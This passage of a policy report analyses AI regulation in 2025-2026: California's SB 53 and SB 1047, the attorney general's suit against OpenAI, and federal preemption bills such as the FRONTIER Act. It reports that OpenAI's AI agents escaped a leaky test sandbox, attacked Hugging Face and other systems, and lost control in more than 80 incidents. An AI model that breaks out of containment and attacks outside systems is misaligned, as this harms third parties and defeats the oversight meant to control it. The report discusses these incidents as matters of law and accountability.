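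Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. Legislators had set those thresholds for more dangerous models than those of 2025. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. The filings are confidential, so even an interested legislator would find compliance hard to judge.

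SB 53 also lets members of the public report potential critical safety incidents to the office, according to the signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025), so Hugging Face or another victim could notify the state itself. But a victim may not know that an AI model was responsible, or whose it was. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not that the agent was OpenAI's.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

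Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident in several ways. He was running for Congress at the time, so he had good reason to say so. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

Incident reporting is his best argument. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The term covered both a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July event fits both descriptions, because OpenAI had asked its models to hack but not to attack Hugging Face, and the sandbox had failed. The bill did not require anyone to prove deception, and its definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations.

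SB 1047 did require that the incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed for the same reasons that make SB 53's third element hard to meet. The bill would therefore have removed two of the three obstacles and left a version of the last one. Wiener's claim is plausible but uncertain.

SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have been less useful because it did not apply when a developer used a model exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The state could have applied the ban only by showing that an evaluation with the filters off and a leaky sandbox was not reasonable. The shutdown requirement would not have helped until someone at OpenAI noticed that the agents had escaped.

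SB 1047's yearly audits might have found the weaknesses in advance, but they would have begun in 2026, so an auditor might not have reached OpenAI's test environments before July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that with the bill in place, California could already have been working out how to run mandatory audits and prevent losses of control.

Eight California members of Congress had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in 2024. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they still did not regret opposing it, and Khanna continued to prefer federal regulation. That preference is reasonable, but the danger was no longer hypothetical and Congress had not passed a federal law.

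### California sues under older laws

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month, his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, both much older than SB 53. The public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and it can also be used to enforce other statutes, since breaking another law counts as an unlawful practice. But *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026),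 a summary of the complaint on LessWrong, says the unlawful practice the Attorney General alleges is the public nuisance. The summary does not list SB 53 among the laws OpenAI is accused of breaking.

This is striking because the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 has rules on both. Bonta may have doubted that the act covered these particular statements and policies.

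The remedies also favour the older laws. Their advantage is not the size of the fines, since the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, against $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which the example developer earns in about 21 minutes. A court could count misleading statements separately and arrive at a much larger sum. More importantly, the older laws let it order OpenAI to change how it tests models, repay money and give up profits.

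At a press conference, Bonta said the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). This standard is close to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, and Bonta is now asking a judge to enforce something similar under laws that don't mention AI.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about them and answered subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

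OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. SB 53 did not cover the breakouts at those two companies either.

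States without a frontier AI law have also acted. Pennsylvania joined 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida, Texas and a group of eight states have sued the company. Vinyas notes that most of those suits treat the rogue agents mainly as a case of OpenAI deceiving ChatGPT's users, while California's treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as victims. Some other states ask for more specific remedies than California does, including a halt to developing or evaluating new models until outsiders verify the safeguards. California evidently did not need SB 53 to bring a case like this.

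The suit may come too late to affect the models that worry Bonta. Garrett Baker, who commented on Vinyas's summary, doubts the case will move fast enough unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is being argued.

### The campaign to amend SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, supported it only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask for a stronger version of the act.

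OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it was asking for rules that would burden it too, though a rival with less money might find them harder to afford.

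The proposal would improve the act considerably. It covers conduct that "could" compromise information, so it would apply before any injury occurred, and it includes unreleased models. OpenAI's definition closely fits the incident that had already embarrassed the company, but it might miss others. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which might not count if they took no confidential information. A loss of control that stayed within OpenAI's own computers might not count either. Monitoring also informs the developer, but the state learns of a problem only if the developer must report it.

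Arnold and Llerena would go further, requiring developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. An agency could update the list of reportable incidents and investigate. To limit the burden, developers could report less urgent incidents periodically, or send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the problem. They also want states to share what they learn with federal officials, since some state laws restrict sharing information about models in internal use.

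OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web doubted there was enough time. Newsom's deadline for signing bills was 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In late October, legislators were still questioning AI executives and calling for "comprehensive" safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

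Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This defence has some merit. Because the act existed, critics could identify the clause that had failed and propose new wording within days, and the company responsible for the incident asked for wider duties instead of arguing against having any. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener had needed a year to get any frontier AI law passed.

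But so far the record better supports those who say legislators weakened the law too much. SB 53 did not produce a mandatory report of the July attack, and Bonta sued under older laws. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, but only after its agents had attacked another company. New York could begin to close the reporting gap before California acts, if the office that Hochul created uses its power to write rules.

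## The federal contest over state AI laws

One act of Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress may specify in a statute which state laws it overrides. If it does not, a court may still find a conflict, for example because a company could not obey both laws at once.

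A president can use an executive order to direct federal officials to sue a state or withhold grants, but the state's law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Federal agencies can displace state law only where Congress has given them the authority.

Much depends on whether Congress sets a floor, meaning a minimum that states can add to, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more. A weak federal law with a ceiling could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. It would also block stricter state laws in the future, including any fix for the reporting gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

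### Two failures in Congress

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while exempting laws that promoted AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that the moratorium offered essentially nothing in place of the blocked laws. Negotiators shortened the ban to five years, but the compromise failed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

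Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, and he is now negotiating another bill that would override state laws. But the vote mattered a great deal to California, which could not have enforced SB 53 under the moratorium. Wiener expanded that bill the week after the vote.

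Republicans tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 25 November Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in protest. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he mentioned deepfake scams, chatbots that drive people towards self-harm, and sexual roleplay with children. Republicans dropped the provision. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

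### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.

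The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or existing federal law. That is difficult for state laws on frontier AI, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI that they could conflict with. The government could argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce, but they treat local and out-of-state developers alike.

A year later, there is no record of a federal suit against any frontier AI law. The Justice Department did sue over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. In August 2026, the department also filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on tools that generate fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). It set up another AI task force in November, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*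 (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

A lawsuit can pressure a state before any judge rules. In May 2026, while the suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law based on notices. Legislators had already amended the act once, so the suits were probably not the only reason.

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement arguing that existing federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's. Colorado had already repealed the rules in question, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

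The frontier laws may have avoided federal lawsuits because they were unattractive targets. The main duties under New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. California's had, but Anthropic had supported SB 53 and OpenAI was asking legislators to strengthen it. In Colorado and Minnesota, by contrast, xAI was already fighting the state. A harsher frontier law might have attracted a federal suit, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that these laws are secure.

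### The March recommendations

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own legislative recommendations, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update, the recommendations would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. States could also decide where to allow AI infrastructure and how their police and schools use AI. But states could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

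The recommendations were politically shrewd. They protected many of the state powers that the attorneys general had defended in November but left the frontier laws unprotected, because those laws regulate developers directly. Congress still had to write a bill.

### What the bills of 2026 would trade

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill.

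Their draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

In exchange, Congress would have created a stronger audit system than any state has. Each large frontier developer would have had to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organisation" within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months. These auditors would have checked compliance and, unlike those in Illinois, would also have had to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If Congress had passed the draft that June, the first audits would have been due by June 2027,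 at least six months before those in Illinois. CAISI would have overseen the system with $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

Bullock thinks federal supervision would also make the existing duties more effective. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their auditors and has no detailed rules on how to conduct an audit, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. He says that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

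Even so, Bullock judged the draft harmful on balance because it would have displaced too many state laws. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he looked at how courts had read similar wording. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, but a federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

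By the same reasoning, the draft would override a state rule about releasing a model if developers could obey it only by changing how they trained the model. Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override laws on children's use of chatbots, such as Idaho's.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft disastrous. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

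#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier provisions and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one sponsor, Erin Houchin, said incidents like a model's escape from its testing environment that week should not be kept secret.

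The bill sorts developers into three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- All frontier developers publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
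- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The bill's lower revenue threshold for large developers would cover some well-funded start-ups that the state laws exempt from their heavier duties. The incidents developers would have to report also include theft of model weights and loss of control, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July break-in.

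Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Renewal would require fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No state law gives officials this power. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. In June they restricted Mythos and Fable through export controls, which Bullock criticises for giving Anthropic no due process.

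The adequacy standard is less demanding than it sounds because it only requires safeguards to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure major diseases could use that expectation to justify a high catastrophic risk.

The penalties are much larger than the states' for a violation that continues. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Suppose the example developer, with $10 billion in annual revenue, failed to publish its framework for 90 days:

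90 × $1 million = $90 million, or about 3.3 days' revenue.

If a state court counted the same failure as one violation, the maximum first fine would be $1 million. In comments on the same daily fine in the June draft, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. A court that counted many violations in one day could impose more under state law. Defying an emergency order for 30 days would bring a fine of $300 million, as much as the EU's maximum for the same company.

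The sponsors narrowed preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. But Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which leaves it unclear whether those laws would stay in force. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that states adopt later. Under the second reading, SB 53 would stay in force, but California could not fix its definition of a reportable incident.

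The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states, and the official in charge could raise the figure but not lower it. King, who supports the bill, wants Congress to allow changes in both directions. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold, and if a state tried to fill this gap by imposing reporting duties on such models, federal law might forbid it.

Preempting state laws before federal rules are ready could create another gap. In June OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the states' frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the state versions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) warns that Congress could preempt working state laws years before federal officials had the methods to replace them. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, so the wait would be about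 six months even if they met the deadline. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules were ready.

The narrower clause won over some critics. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Carson acknowledged improvements but still objected to the preemption, and the group also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

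ARI supported a different bill, which Rep. Ted Lieu and a colleague introduced after OpenAI's incident. Lieu's office describes it as a "kill switch" bill that would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including model weights. The bill is reminiscent of SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

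#### The Senate draft and the November revision

A Senate proposal went further than either House bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decisions in court.

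This would bring back at the federal level the kind of rule that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047 and Hochul removed from the RAISE Act. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported later that month that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's more serious dangers before the midterms.

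The Democrats' victory in the House changed the terms again. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal minimum would override weaker state laws but let states keep more protective ones.

Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since New York's 72 hours is stricter than the 15 days in the June draft. Audits are harder to compare. Illinois applies its audit to every large frontier developer, while the audit in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would examine whether safeguards are adequate but cover only the very largest companies. Developers could spend years in court over such comparisons unless Congress lets both duties stand.

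| Proposal | Main additions to state law | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Licensed auditors who judge safeguards; daily fines | Three-year ban on state rules for AI development | Discussion draft, superseded in July |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Adequacy reviews for the largest developers; emergency orders; wider incident reporting | Ban on new state duties in three areas of catastrophic risk | In two House committees; no vote |
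| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; power to block releases | Would override state AI laws; extent unpublished | Under negotiation; no text by mid-September |
| House revision (November) | Federal minimum based on the FRONTIER Act | Stronger state laws survive | Outline for the new Congress |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill after its referral to the two committees on 23 July. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so if this one has not passed by January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

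### The renewed push for stronger rules

Demands for federal rules grew during the same months. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general called on Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Ten months earlier, a larger coalition had written to Congress mainly to defend the states' powers.

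Anthropic had already proposed in June that government be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests. Khan contrasts this with OpenAI's plan, under which federal testers could not stop a release. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

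David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford to comply with rules that a new competitor might not be able to. But the waiting period and the power to block training would most burden the leading developers, including Anthropic. Congress could also limit the burden on newcomers with spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act.

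Trump's position moved back and forth. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to deal with AI. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Sponsors of a modest federal law could cite some of these remarks, but they could not rely on him to sign one with a duty of care.

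### What the coalition was defending

Frontier laws such as SB 53 survived every attempt at preemption, but many of their defenders opposed preemption mainly to protect consumers and children. In November 2025 the attorneys general stressed children, scams and the right of states to protect their residents. Public Citizen's objections to the June draft concerned consumers, workers and children. Public Knowledge changed sides when Obernolte and Trahan spared state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, even though they still targeted the frontier laws.

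Some safety advocates would give up state laws in exchange for strong federal rules. Bullock considers this a reasonable exchange, and predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the June draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly displaced only the frontier laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also accept narrow preemption if the federal framework met the group's minimum conditions. If Congress replaced SB 53 with mandatory adequacy reviews and emergency powers, the safety community's influence would have grown despite the loss of a state law.

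The concessions that supporters of preemption now offer in return are better evidence of that influence. In 2025 they offered no safety rules. By September 2026 Cruz was discussing a duty of care and a federal power to block releases. The state laws helped shape these offers, since Obernolte and Trahan copied some of the June draft's transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. CSIS had also suggested that the state experiments could provide a blueprint for federal law. But Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in also changed what politicians were willing to consider, and sponsors risk little by making an offer in a bill that never reaches a vote.

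Congress has not yet seriously tested support for the frontier laws themselves. Neither chamber has voted on a bill that would replace only those laws with weak federal rules and leave child protection and consumer laws alone. Safety groups would oppose such a bill, but with far fewer allies than they had in 2025.

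## Whether safety advocates caused these outcomes

Safety groups co-sponsored SB 53, and Obernolte and Trahan later copied parts of it into their federal draft. This suggests the groups had influence, but legislators might have passed SB 53 anyway because an incident frightened them, voters were angry, or companies did not mind. Crediting the advocates requires showing that the law would have been absent or weaker without them.

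The evidence on whether safety groups changed the outcome of California's 2025 legislative session is indirect, because nobody can observe how the session would have gone without them. It consists of where the legislation's wording came from, who worked on it, and the order of events.

### Tracing the safety framework

A researcher can trace a clause by finding the earliest written version of the duty it imposes, comparing each later version with it, and recording who made each change. The trace supports the claim that advocates influenced the clause if they wrote the idea down first and carried it from one document to the next. It counts against that claim if someone else had the same idea independently, or if opponents rewrote the clause before it became law.

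The compulsory safety framework is a good clause to try because every frontier law includes it.

| Date | Document | What it asked of developers | Who put it forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Responsible scaling proposal | State what present protections can handle and when to stop | ARC Evals, the non-profit team that became METR |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | A voluntary policy with a promise to pause | Anthropic, which credited ARC Evals |
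| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | A published framework, with no penalty for writing none | The British and South Korean governments |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | A compulsory protocol, backed by a duty of reasonable care | Wiener and three sponsoring groups |
| July 2025 | SB 53 as expanded | A protocol to publish and follow, with audits from 2030 | Wiener and three sponsoring groups |
| September 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | A "frontier AI framework" for large developers, with no audit | Wiener, after objections from industry |

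In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose and campaign for it. According to the California Senate, SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Encode and Economic Security California Action then sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. Safety groups were therefore present when the idea began and both times Wiener tried to make it compulsory.

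Opponents shaped the last amendments, made in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says these amendments, which included changing "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks," were meant to address opponents' concerns.

The clause also draws on academic work. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which summarises bills for California's senators, quotes a letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies. They wrote that some required parts of the protocols came from the California working group's report, and others from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the working group, had opposed SB 1047.

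Helen Toner of Georgetown University, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called transparency "one of the AI policy ideas with the most consensus behind it", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. If she was right, California might have passed some kind of disclosure law without the safety groups. It is less likely that such a law would have been built around capability thresholds and catastrophic risk, because that structure goes back to the 2023 proposal.

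### Sponsors, experts and officials

Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, worked on SB 53. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed him for all documents concerning the bill or its potential impact on the company. OpenAI evidently thought he mattered, but the subpoena doesn't show how much of the bill he wrote.

The safety groups also had many allies. The Senate analysis of SB 53 lists 48 supporters and eight opponents. By a rough count, a third of the supporters work mainly on severe risks from AI. The rest include labour unions, the California Democratic Party, Common Sense Media and the University of California. When Newsom signed the bill, the Economic Security Project (2025), whose affiliate had co-sponsored it, gave the public computing cluster as much prominence as the transparency standards. The Assembly passed the final text by 45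 votes to 7, and some of those 45 may have cared more about cheap computing for universities than about catastrophic risk.

In Europe, members of the safety community helped write the rules. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement and publicly supported SB 1047, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code of Practice. Drafting rules is better evidence of influence than sponsoring a bill, since a sponsor has to persuade a legislator to accept each clause. But the AI Act had fixed the main duties before the drafters met, so they influenced the details.

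People from the AI safety community led the safety institutes at first, including Paul Christiano in the United States and Ian Hogarth in Britain. They probably influenced what the institutes tested. The next US administration still narrowed the American institute's mission, despite Christiano's appointment.

People have kept moving between these organisations. Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report on SB 53 credits 18 writers and advisers, and its author notes record that six have changed jobs:

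- Michael Chen went from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Carnegie to Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, an adviser, went from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI.
- Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.
- Marta Ziosi went from Oxford to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

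One small pool of people thus supplies the researchers who advise on the law, the officials who run it, the funders, and staff at the companies it regulates. People can carry ideas in any direction when they change jobs, and a researcher who hopes to work for a company may go easier on it. The eighteen people here were chosen for their expertise in frontier AI, so we can't tell from them how common such moves are. Hiring a specialist also doesn't guarantee the result safety advocates want, since the Office of Emergency Services decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in.

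### Rules that companies already followed

A sceptic could say that SB 53 passed because it required so little. Its own sponsors wrote in a letter that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily, and Wiener said the bill would make voluntary commitments enforceable, eWeek reports. The September amendments then removed much of what went beyond existing practice, including the audits.

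This explains the law's content well but is less convincing about why there was a law at all. Most of the industry never asked for one. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill demanded impractically detailed planning for speculative misuse. TechNet, which represents Google among others, also opposed it. The Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance from OpenAI or Meta on the bill, but OpenAI lobbied against it. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three days after the amendments and four days before the Assembly vote, and KQED reports that it was the first large AI company to do so.

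Companies had adopted safety frameworks after a non-profit proposed them, so their willingness in 2025 to see these practices written into law was partly a result of the safety community's earlier influence.

### Advantage over smaller rivals

Large companies may also welcome regulation because it costs their competitors more. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, says of the company, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The article reports that some members of Congress share this suspicion.

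The reasoning is sound because many compliance costs are fixed. If a yearly audit and the staff to support it cost $2 million, the example developer, with $10 billion in revenue, would spend 0.02 per cent of its revenue on them. A rival with $600 million in revenue would spend 0.33 per cent, about 17 times the share.

But the state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from their heavier duties, so the start-ups in question would pay nothing for the audit. The companies' behaviour does not fit the argument either. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, whose xAI was a newcomer, supported it. In 2025 OpenAI told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not, but it still lobbied against SB 53.

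The argument is stronger for OpenAI's later change of position. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, who said the stricter duties OpenAI wanted could protect established companies with a regulatory "moat". Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in.

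### Incidents and public opinion

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in that July came too late to have caused the EU's Code, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The EU published its Code in July 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026.

The Illinois case is less clear, because legislators there added the audit requirement in May 2026, when Mythos was already in the news. They finished before the break-in became public.

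In Washington, political action followed alarming events. Mythos prompted Trump's testing order and Trahan's support for federal legislation, and the FRONTIER Act came two days after OpenAI's admission. Safety advocates don't deserve credit for the alarm, but they deserve some credit for giving worried legislators a tested text to copy, since no such text was available in 2023.

Public opinion also seems to have moved too late to explain the first laws. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But people who dislike AI don't necessarily vote on the issue. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg also cites, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. California and New York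 had finished legislating by the time of these polls.

In the November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The three polls asked different questions, so they do not form a trend, but together they suggest that AI became a pressing issue for voters only during 2026. Before that, voters approved of safety rules when pollsters asked, so legislators probably ran little risk in backing them, but somebody still had to bring them a bill.

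### Lobbying and campaign money

Industry had far more money for lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives federal totals for the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
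|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

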